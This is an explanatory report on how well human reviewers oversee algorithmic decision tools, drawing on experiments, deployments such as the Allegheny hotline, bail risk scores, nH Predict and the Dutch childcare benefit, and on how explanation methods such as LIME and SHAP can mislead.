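Judging each decision by its result can also be unfair to the reviewer. *In Search of Verifiability* imagines a person who is right 60 per cent of the time working with an AI that is right 99.999 per cent of the time. If she always accepts the AI's answer, she will eventually accept a wrong one, which would count as overreliance if judged by its result. But accepting was sensible because she had no better way to decide. The paper proposes calling reliance appropriate when a person accepts advice from an AI that can be *expected* to do better than she would. This definition is fairer to her,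 but it can make a reviewer who never objects look ideal, so it is a poor measure of whether patients are safe.

A reviewer can lose accuracy by following the software too often or too rarely, or by overruling it in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates these losses by comparing people with an ideally rational decision-maker who faces the same task. A nurse who overrules the software too often might improve if she learned how accurate it is, but one who overrules it in the wrong cases needs better information about individual patients.

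Researchers have not settled on one measure of appropriate reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found only 22 studies since 2018 that met their criteria for measuring it objectively. Twenty of those studies involved people who were new to the task.

### Do reviewers correct discrimination?

Lawmakers want reviewers to prevent unfairness as well as inaccuracy. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight partly to protect fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination. But *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that in hiring, for example, nobody may know what the unbiased outcome would have been. Researchers then can't calculate *c* and *k*, and have to look instead at how often people from different groups are chosen.

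*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports a large experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job, and decided how much of a small loan to pay back. The researchers then trained AI models to predict from personal details who would do well. A "discriminatory" version used gender and nationality, and favoured men and Germans. A "fair" version left out those two inputs but still used others that could disadvantage people, such as age and income.

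The reviewers were 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in the same two countries. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Their payment depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed. 460 reviewers had no AI, 474 had recommendations from the fair version and 477 had them from the discriminatory one. The researchers told those with recommendations which version they had, and warned those with the discriminatory version that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how the applicant's gender and nationality had affected the grade. Few reviewers in real workplaces get this much help in spotting a biased system.

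The professionals followed the discriminatory AI just as often as the fair one. Even when the AI strongly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. This cost them money. Bank staff with the discriminatory AI chose applicants who repaid 110 points on average, while the applicants it recommended would have repaid 120. In both professions, people with an AI chose no better than colleagues without one.

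The discriminatory AI still influenced who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals tended to prefer women and Germans. With the discriminatory AI, they chose Italians less often, and this shift was larger among Italian professionals, who had shown no such bias without AI.

The results on gender are less clear. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, reports that the discriminatory AI turned a bias against men into a bias against women. The detailed analysis in the 2025 report finds that the bias against men shrank overall and that a bias against women appeared among male professionals. The fair AI removed the gender bias but did not change German professionals' bias against Italians.

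Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight did not prevent discrimination. This is right, at least for nationality, when the reviewers are compared with people working alone. But they very probably discriminated less than the discriminatory AI would have alone, because they ignored so much of its advice. They ignored the fair AI's advice just as much, though, and their own preferences for certain kinds of applicant influenced their choices as strongly as they did without AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) warns that oversight may even perpetuate discrimination. This could happen, for example, if reviewers who are free to override biased recommendations also override unbiased ones.

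The warning may have had so little effect partly because the discriminatory AI gave more profitable advice than the fair one. The professionals may also not have taken in the warning, since they later rated both versions about equally fair. The 13 who were interviewed tended to put their employer's interests first and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The stakes were only a few euros and the "job" was adding numbers, so the experiment doesn't measure how much real recruiters discriminate. But it does show that telling experienced professionals about a system's bias and letting them overrule it may not be enough to make them correct it.

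### Is the better of the two a fair comparison?

Hospitals, courts and banks are often not allowed to let a machine decide alone. Sele and Chugunova note that the EU's data protection law restricts full delegation to a machine of decisions that have legal or similar effects on a person. Where a machine cannot decide alone, it seems too strict to fault a reviewer for doing worse than the machine would have done.

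Vaccaro and colleagues accept part of this. They say that people alone are a suitable comparison where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, or where a person might prevent rare but very serious errors. The results look much better on that comparison, with people using AI outperforming people alone by g = 0.64. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because the researchers found signs that studies favouring people with AI were more likely to be published.

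This is the right comparison for a hospital deciding whether to give its nurses the software, but it doesn't show whether the nurses protect patients from the software's mistakes. In the example with 100 patients, the nurse got 76 right alone and 85 with the software. The software alone would have got 90 right. She did better with it because it is good and she often accepted its advice. On balance, she made its answers worse when she changed them.

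The stricter test may have a basis in law. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), describes meaningful oversight as active involvement that "improves the quality of the decisions taken by the system", as opposed to a formality. A reviewer who makes those decisions less accurate can meet this standard only if she improves them in another way, such as by catching the most harmful errors or treating people more fairly. It would be circular to require review because it catches mistakes and then excuse reviewers from catching them because the law requires review.

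An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, recommended randomised trials for each high-risk use to find out whether oversight works. It opposed deploying a system as it stood if reviewers could not prevent its biases. A hospital could run such a trial without letting software discharge patients. It could record the software's answers, the nurses' first judgements and their final decisions, and compare all three with what happened to the patients, although it could not observe how the patients it kept in would have done at home.

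## What happens to human review inside real institutions?

In most experiments, participants who disagree with a machine risk no more than a few euros, whereas an employee who disagrees may need a supervisor's approval, miss a target, or have to defend herself if the case goes wrong. Evidence from working institutions is messier because nobody controls the conditions, but it reflects these pressures. Four deployments are documented well enough to examine: a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania, bail hearings in American courts, an insurer's decisions about nursing-home stays, and the Dutch tax office's checks on childcare benefit.

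### A child-abuse hotline with wrong risk scores

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Call workers decide whether to "screen in" a report, which sends a social worker to the family, or screen it out. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20. Two statistical models estimated how likely each child was to be placed outside the home and how likely the child was to be reported again. The worker saw the highest score that either model gave to any child in the report, with no reasons given for it. If a child scored 18 or more for placement outside the home, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to screen it out.

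After the launch, the tool computed some scores from wrong data. Database queries sometimes returned a zero where the records held another value, so a family with a long history could look like a family with none. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. Researchers could not ethically plant such errors among real reports of child abuse, but these had happened by accident. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers had seen with the correct scores.

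The workers did pay attention to the tool. They screened in about 45 per cent of reports both before and after the launch, probably because the county investigates as many as it has staff for. But they chose different reports after the launch. Among reports whose correct score put them in the mandatory group, the share screened in rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

They also overrode it often. Even with the need for a supervisor's approval, they screened out 34 per cent of the reports that carried the mandatory label. When the label was itself a product of the fault, they screened out 43 per cent. They were better still at spotting scores that were too low:

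| Reports displayed with a score of 11 to 15 | Share screened in | Share of those screened in that led to services for the family |
|---|---|---|
| Correct score was higher | Almost 60% | More than half |
| All others | Around 30% | 15% |

The last column matters because "correct" in this study only means the score the model would have given with the right data, and the model can also be wrong about a child. A social worker who had visited the family decided whether to open a case, so the call workers seem to have picked out families who needed help, not just agreed with a corrected score.

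Workers protected families less well from scores that were too high. Except among the highest scores, they were about as likely to screen in a report with an inflated score as one with a correct score. They also sent a social worker to 57 per cent of the families with a false mandatory label, although some of these families would have had a visit anyway.

De-Arteaga and colleagues credit several features of the workplace. The workers had listened to the call and could open the same records that the tool drew on, and the fault had corrupted the tool's inputs but not the records. A worker could therefore read the file, form her own view of the family and act on it, even if she didn't recognise that the score was wrong. She had time to do this, and practice, because until August 2016 she had made these decisions without a score. The county also treated the score as one consideration among several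 and did not expect workers to follow it every time. These are the researchers' judgements, based partly on conversations with staff, and no experiment has tested each feature separately.

An explanation listing the tool's inputs might have helped workers notice the false zeros, or it might have led them to trust the list and stop opening the records.

The workers apparently did not discover the fault, even though they corrected many of its effects. Each override looks like a difference of opinion about one family. Somebody has to collect and compare many overrides to see that they have a common cause, and that is a separate job from answering calls.

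### Judges and pretrial risk scores

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and often whether he must pay cash bail to get out. Risk tools estimate how likely he is to miss his court date or commit a new crime if released. One such tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), computes its scores from his age, the current charge and his criminal record. The judge sees the scores and a recommendation, and can normally reject the recommendation without anyone's approval.

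When a judge rejects an algorithm's recommendation, it is hard to tell whether she was right. If she jails a man despite a recommendation to release him, nobody finds out whether he would have come to court, so a simple count of outcomes covers only the people judges released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed statistical methods to deal with this gap and applied them to bail decisions in one American city. They found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

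The same study found suggestive evidence that the better judges make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacks and overreact less to striking events. Workers in Allegheny County also drew on information of their own. A court can't easily act on this finding. To reserve overrides for the judges who are good at them, it would have to follow many of each judge's cases and estimate what the detained defendants would have done if released. Judges have no such estimate of their own records, so they can't know whether they are among the better ones.

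*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of the PSA in which the judge received the assessment only in cases chosen at random. The researchers scored each decision by what the defendant would have done if released without cash bail. A decision was a mistake if it imposed cash bail on someone who would have behaved well without it, or did not impose it on someone who would have got into trouble. By this measure, the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate. The algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge, and so would a large language model that the researchers tested.

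*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of preliminary data from the trial, also found that the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. It found some signs that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom it rated as risky. It also suggested that the PSA's recommendations were harsher than necessary unless a community places great weight on preventing missed court dates and new crimes.

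An algorithm did better than most judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues, and another did worse than the judge in the trial, but the two studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues looked at the cases in which judges departed from a recommendation, while the trial compared complete sets of decisions, in another court and with its own definition of a mistake. Judges may be worse than one algorithm at choosing when to depart from a recommendation and better than another at deciding bail in general. Neither study supports the assumption that judges will make better decisions once they receive recommendations. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk tools in criminal justice and concluded that they have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

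Judges may follow recommendations because doing so protects them from blame, rather than because the recommendations are accurate. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail decisions made with and without recommendations. A lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright suggests that judges face less blame for a mistake when they have followed a recommendation, because if a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the official tool advised his release.

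Electoral pressure can make judges harsher. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and that their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. The extra detentions seem to have protected the judges more than the public, since rates of misconduct before trial hardly changed.

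People can also override recommendations differently for different groups. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier work by Albright, who found that the gap in jail rates between Black and white defendants in Kentucky widened after the state introduced risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the tool more, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black. But in Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the tool neither clearly widened nor clearly narrowed racial differences.

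### nH Predict and the length of a nursing-home stay

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. When a patient leaves hospital but can't yet manage at home, the plan may pay for rehabilitation in a nursing home, and somebody has to decide when to stop paying. The company naviHealth, owned by the insurer UnitedHealth Group, manages these stays for UnitedHealth's plans and for other insurers. Its staff use software called nH Predict. According to patients who are suing the company, as summarised in The Hospitalist, the software compares the patient's diagnosis, age and living situation with a database of six million patients to estimate a length of stay and a discharge date.

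An investigation by the health news outlet STAT found that naviHealth expected its case managers to keep patients' stays close to the length the software projected. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024), the company set a target of keeping stays within 3 per cent of the projected days and later narrowed it to less than 1 per cent. An article in the AI Incident Database dates the two targets to 2022 and 2023, and adds that case managers who missed them faced discipline or dismissal. One case manager, Lynch, told STAT that the company had fired her for missing the target and falling behind on her caseload paperwork.

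A margin of 1 per cent leaves almost no room for judgement. Walter, a patient in STAT's reporting, had a predicted stay of 16.6 days, and 1 per cent of that is about four hours. The Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI* describes the target as applying overall, which would allow a case manager to keep one patient longer if others left sooner. But with twenty patients like Walter, she would have only about three extra days to share among them.

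Physicians were supposed to be a second check, but the Association of Health Care Journalists reports that they deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued that a patient needed more time. STAT reporters Ross and Herman obtained records in which a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate while asserting that Walter no longer qualified. Her insurer refused payment two days later. The citation shows that the one person meant to judge independently of the estimate had seen it, but it doesn't prove that the estimate decided the matter, because the physician may also have studied Walter's condition.

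UnitedHealth Group says that it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) calls the software a tool that helps patients and care teams plan. It says that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve further days but cannot refuse them. A coordinator who can't tell whether a stay is medically necessary refers the case to one of about 122 physicians, who reviews the patient's clinical information individually. The company's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) calls the allegation that the company replaced physicians false, and its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, again denies nearly everything in the complaint.

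The company's account of its procedure and the journalists' account of the targets could both be accurate. If only physicians refused payment, but coordinators lost their jobs when stays ran past the date the software predicts, coordinators would have a strong reason to send patients to a physician for review as that date approached. The software would then influence which patients face a refusal, even though physicians make the decisions.

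*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general, examined requests for nursing home admission in June 2024. The contractor naviHealth handled half of these requests and denied 14 per cent of them. Insurers denied 11 per cent of the requests they handled themselves, and other contractors denied 9 per cent. Insurers reversed 97 per cent of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. The inspector general concluded from the high reversal rates across all insurers that some patients did not initially get care they needed.

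These figures concern admission, not the end of a stay, and the inspector general does not mention nH Predict. They also cover only the patients who appealed, 18 per cent across all insurers. Out of every 1,000 requests, naviHealth denied 140. If 18 per cent of those patients appealed, about 25 did so and about 24 won, which left about 115 denials in place. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the share of mistakes among those 115 may be lower than 97 per cent. But even if it were much lower, appeals would have corrected only a minority of the errors.

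The lawsuit has made a different figure famous, a "90 per cent error rate". HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* traces it to the plaintiffs' claim that about 90 per cent of appealed denials were reversed, while only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Even if the claim is right, it covers only the few denials that patients challenged, so it doesn't measure the software's accuracy.

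The family of Gene Lokken and other patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed the other two, which are based on the insurance contract, because UnitedHealth's documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The remaining legal question is whether the company kept that promise, not whether its software was accurate or its targets fair.

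The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) requires the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its makers designed it to replace physicians' decisions, and how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined its coordinators. The company does not have to hand over the source code or the underlying data. The order mentions a US Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The order expressly does not decide whether the software makes coverage decisions.

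By August 2026, neither side had questioned witnesses under oath, and the court had not considered whether the plaintiffs can represent all affected patients. In September, a *Scheduling Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let the company add a defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. Humana, another insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar suit and filed its *Answer to Amended Complaint* (2025) a year earlier. As of early October 2026, the Minnesota court had made no finding on the central allegation.

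### The Dutch childcare benefit

The Dutch tax office also pays benefits, including one that covers part of the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a model to score each application for risk, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand. According to Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), these officials knew that an application had been rated high-risk but received no information about why. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

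An official in this position can't test the suspicion, because nobody has told her what it is. If the screen had shown "high risk, partly because the applicant is not Dutch", she could have recognised that nationality was not evidence of fraud and that using it might be illegal. Without a reason, she could only search the file for something that would justify the flag. Childcare paperwork contains many possible justifications, such as a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution.

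The tax office applied the rules so strictly that a family could lose its whole benefit over a minor fault, and it often demanded repayment of tens of thousands of euros. It also had a financial reason not to clear flagged files. According to Amnesty, the anti-fraud work had to recover enough money to pay for itself, and a family with correct paperwork brought in nothing. Public accounts of the scandal focus on the families and contain little information about how often officials cleared a flagged file.

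Tens of thousands of parents suffered, and many fell into debt that lasted for years. A parliamentary committee titled its December 2020 report *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), and the government resigned the following month. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax office 2.75 million euros for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

The risk model was only part of the cause. In some of the best-known cases, investigators who suspected a childminding agency stopped the benefits of all its customers, and they needed no risk score to do so. The all-or-nothing repayment rule, which the highest administrative court upheld until 2019, harmed families however the tax office had selected them, so showing the official a good explanation would not have protected a family from it.

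The call workers in Allegheny County didn't receive reasons for the scores either, yet they caught many errors. One difference is that they handled every report that came in, whether it scored low or high, and started from the caller's account of the child. The Dutch officials received only files that a model had already flagged as suspicious, so they had no ordinary files for comparison and could not catch anything the model had missed. Their office also treated small mistakes as fraud, so an official who shared that view would have had little reason to doubt a flag.

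### Permission, targets and time

Written permission to override software is a poor guide to how freely people override it. Call workers in Allegheny County had to ask a supervisor before rejecting a mandatory label, yet they rejected a third of those labels. At naviHealth, coordinators could extend a stay on their own authority, according to the company, but if the reports are right, they risked their jobs by doing so.

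Holding staff to a prediction also makes it harder to tell whether the prediction is any good. Suppose a hospital rewards its nurses for sending patients home on the predicted date. More patients will then leave on that date, whether or not they are ready, and the software will look more accurate. If its developers later retrain it on those stays, it will learn from discharges that its own predictions helped cause. To find errors, managers would need other evidence, such as readmissions or successful appeals.

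Time limits what a reviewer can do even when nobody discourages her from overriding the software. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes a suit against another insurer, Cigna, over a system that allegedly let its doctors deny claims in batches, at about one per second. If this is true, the doctors cannot have read the patients' files, and their approval added only a signature. Most workplaces are less extreme, but reviewers there can still have too little time. A nurse who needs four minutes to check a discharge date against the chart would need two hours for thirty patients. If she has twenty minutes before the morning round, she can check five dates and must accept the other twenty-five unchecked.

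### Losing the skill to review

The call workers in Allegheny County had learned to assess reports before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well. Bainbridge had the same worry about industrial operators, who lose practice once a machine does their routine work.

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues looked for this effect among doctors who perform colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the study in detail. AI tools can mark suspicious growths on the live video. A common measure of quality is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced AI into routine practice, but doctors still did some examinations without it.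 The study compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after.

| Examinations without AI | Number | With at least one adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before routine use of AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After routine use of AI | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |

All 19 doctors were experienced. They found growths in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000 (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 105), and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the examinations.

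The decline may still have other causes. Budzyń and colleagues did not assign doctors or patients to AI at random, and they observed one country for a few months. The patients may have differed between the two periods in ways the adjustment missed, or something else may have changed in the clinics. Prospective trials, such as the one reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), can better rule out such explanations.

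Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have grown used to seeing a box around each growth and searched less carefully without the boxes. Inattention is a plausible explanation because three months seems a short time for an experienced doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like. The cause matters because a reminder might restore attention, but lost skill would take practice to rebuild.

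The study measured doctors working without AI and did not test how well they correct its mistakes. But to notice a growth that the software has missed, a doctor must find it as she would if she were working alone. If she now finds fewer growths by herself, she is likely to catch fewer of the software's misses too. The share of errors that a reviewer catches, which the earlier arithmetic used, can therefore fall over time, and a hospital that tested its reviewers only in the first month would not know.

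### The moral crumple zone

When an accident occurs, such a reviewer can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*, someone who takes responsibility for an outcome over which they had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a person in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the system and the organisation behind it.

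One of Elish's cases is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots steered the aircraft into a stall. All 228 people on board died. Elish does not deny that the pilots made serious errors, but automation had taken over most of their flying, so they had little practice for suddenly having to take control. Accounts that blame only "pilot error" leave out the people who designed this division of labour.

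Albright's bail judges seem to have had the opposite experience, since a judge who followed a lenient recommendation had some protection from blame because she could cite it in her defence. The difference may lie in whether the reviewer follows the software or departs from it, and in how much power she has. A case manager who departs from a predicted date has no such protection, and she could lose her job for it if the reports about naviHealth are right. Judges and case managers therefore both have a reason to agree with the software, whatever they think of the case.

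The Dutch scandal only partly fits Elish's idea, because the blame eventually reached the cabinet. But for years before that, it fell on the parents, whom the tax office treated as fraudsters and who had even less control over the risk model than the officials did.

The record of a bad discharge from the hospital ward would include the nurse's name and the time she accepted the discharge date. Unless someone deliberately added these details, it would leave out that she had twenty-nine other patients to see that morning, that the date came without an explanation, and that a manager wanted the bed.

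## How does software explain a single decision, and is the explanation true?

If the hospital asked its supplier to add a reason to each discharge date, the supplier could choose among several methods. Most of them run a second calculation after the software has produced the date, and that calculation can give a wrong reason for a correct date.

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the output. It does not depend on whether the output, such as a discharge date, is correct. How people respond to explanations is a separate question. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 27 articles and found that the type of explanation alone made no significant difference to how well people decided.

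### Models simple enough to read

Some models need no second calculation to explain a decision, because a person can read the model itself. A bank could decide on loans with a short list of rules: refuse anyone who missed two payments last year, then refuse anyone whose debts exceed half their income, and approve everyone else. An applicant refused under the second rule can check the decision against her own figures and see that nothing else counted.

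A *decision tree* works similarly, with a series of questions that branch according to the answers. In an *additive model*, each input contributes its own amount and the score is the sum. A developer can plot each contribution as a curve, so anyone can look up how much the model adds for an applicant aged 25 or 60.

When the model itself serves as the explanation, the explanation is faithful. This only helps if a person can understand the model, and a decision tree with four thousand branches is no easier to follow than a neural network.

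### Imitating the model near one case

Software that combines hundreds of trees, or a neural network with millions of weights, is too large to read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a method called LIME that builds a small, readable imitation of such a model. The imitation only has to be accurate for cases close to the one in question. For a loan applicant, it would work like this:

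1. The software makes many altered copies of her application, each with some of the facts removed or changed.
2. It runs every copy through the bank's model and records the score.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that most resemble her real application.
4. It fits a simple weighted sum to those scores, using only a handful of inputs.

The weights in that sum are the explanation. LIME searches for the simple model *g* that minimizes L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). Here *f* is the bank's model, *L* measures how badly *g* imitates it on the altered copies, *π* gives nearer copies more weight, and *Ω* penalizes complexity. For a medical prediction of flu, the explanation might be a short list in which sneezing and headache count towards flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

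Such lists can expose a bad model even when its accuracy is high. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a program that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The program was right for 94 per cent of new posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion. The word appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those happened to be about atheism.

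The method can also fail without the list showing it. If the score changes abruptly around the applicant's case, no weighted sum will imitate it well. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the software can estimate and display how good the imitation is, so the reader would know when to ignore the explanation. The copies are also random, and someone must decide how close a copy has to be to count as near, so two runs can produce different reasons for the same refusal. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examined such sources of uncertainty and warned against overlooking them.

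### Dividing the score among its causes

A *feature attribution* assigns each input a share of the output. LIME's weights are one example. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed another, called SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among people who earned it together. The rule gives each factor its *Shapley value*:

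φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

In this formula, *n* is the number of factors and v(S) is the score when only the factors in the set *S* are present. The sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out factor *i*. The second bracket is how much the score rises when *i* is added to *S*. The first bracket is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the factors in *S* come before *i*. The Shapley value is therefore the average rise in the score from adding *i*, taken over every order in which the factors could be added.

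Suppose a bank's model gives each applicant a risk score between 0 and 1. Factor A is a recent missed payment and factor B is a large existing debt.

| Factors present | Risk score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| A alone | 0.3 |
| B alone | 0.4 |
| A and B | 0.7 |

An applicant with both factors scores 0.7, which is 0.5 more than someone with neither. Two factors can arrive in two orders:

| Order | Rise due to A | Rise due to B |
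|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| B first, then A | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The explanation would attribute 0.2 to the missed payment and 0.3 to the debt, which add up to the 0.5 that needed explaining. Removing the missed payment would lower her score by 0.3, not the 0.2 a reader would naturally expect, because the first table shows that an applicant with the debt alone scores 0.4. Removing the debt would lower it by 0.4, to 0.3.

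The difference arises because the two factors are worse together than apart. Separately they add 0.1 and 0.2, and together they add another 0.2. The Shapley rule splits that extra 0.2 equally between them, whereas removing either factor eliminates all of it.

This could mislead the applicant. If the bank refuses everyone who scores 0.45 or more, she might subtract 0.2 from her score of 0.7, get 0.5 and decide that clearing the missed payment from her record would be pointless. Clearing it would actually lower her score to 0.4, and the bank would approve the loan.

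Neither the attributions nor the effects of a change show whether 0.7 is the right score. If only 30 in 100 people like her fail to repay, the score should be 0.3. The attributions would still be 0.2 and 0.3, because they divide up whatever number the model produces.

The rule is appealing because Lundberg and Lee proved that it is the only additive method of assigning shares with three desirable properties. The shares and the starting score must sum to the output, an absent factor must get a share of zero, and if the model changes so that a factor contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its share must not fall. None of these properties guarantees that a share equals the effect of removing the factor.

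*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) covers SHAP and every other method whose shares add up in a similar way. It proves that, for models of even moderate complexity, these shares cannot be relied on to predict how the model would respond to a changed input better than random guessing would, unless one makes strong extra assumptions about the data or how the model learned. The problem in the two-factor example is milder, since the attributions there at least point in the right direction.

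Real software also needs a rule for scoring an application "without" a factor, since most models can't score one with a blank in it. SHAP averages the model's predictions over other values the missing input could have taken, starting from the average prediction when nothing about the applicant is known. Thirty factors have more than a billion combinations, so the software usually estimates the shares from a sample or uses shortcuts for particular types of model.

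### Changes that would have altered the outcome

A *counterfactual explanation* answers the applicant's question by naming a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it to help people understand decisions, contest them and get a different result next time. The software searches for the application closest to hers that would have received the opposite decision. For the woman with a score of 0.7, "you would have got the loan without the missed payment" is a true answer.

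Anyone with access to the model can check such a statement by running the altered application. But "you would have got the loan with a smaller debt" is equally true, and which change counts as smaller depends on how the software compares a missed payment with a sum of money. The statement also assumes everything else stays the same. An applicant who is advised to earn more and moves to a better-paid job may find that the model now lowers her score because she has just started it.

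### Similar past cases

Software can also point to earlier cases. The nurse might see five pneumonia patients of about the same age, four of whom went home on the fourth day. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) compares this to how doctors and lawyers check a decision against precedent.

Whether the cases are a true explanation depends on how the software works. A *nearest-neighbour* model finds the most similar past patients and computes its prediction from their outcomes, so those patients did determine the date. If a neural network produced the date and a separate search then found patients who look similar, those patients may have had no particular influence on it. The nurse would see the same screen either way. She would also need to know what the software treats as similar, because five patients who match on age and illness may all have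 had somebody at home.

### When two explanations of one decision disagree

Because these methods calculate different things, they can give different reasons for the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 of them had often seen two methods give conflicting explanations of a prediction. One described a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The data scientist said they could trust the prediction with the first explanation but not with the second. People who choose the explanation that makes sense are assuming that the model is sensible, which they were supposed to use the explanation to check.

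Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets and confirmed that the methods often disagreed. They also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as always choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

A later paper, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), argues that many of these disagreements are between methods that measure different quantities, so agreement would be surprising. Its checklist covers whether the two methods explain the same output, divide the inputs in the same way and give the same meaning to a missing factor. A method is unstable only if its results differ when all three are held fixed. By this standard, the 0.2 and the 0.3 for the missed payment don't conflict, because they measure different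 quantities.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trained models so that different explanation methods would agree about them. Data scientists then don't have to choose between methods, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

Attributions also depend on the baseline, the case used for comparison. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) found that changing the baseline can make a relevant input look irrelevant. In the loan example, the attributions of 0.2 and 0.3 came from comparing the applicant with somebody who had neither factor. If the bank compares her instead with somebody who also missed a payment, the starting score is 0.3, the debt gets the whole difference of 0.4, and the missed payment gets nothing.

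### Explanations that hide a discriminatory rule

A lender could use that last calculation to conceal discrimination without tampering with the method or getting the arithmetic wrong. If it compares a refused woman only with other women, her sex gets a share of zero, however much it contributed to the refusal.

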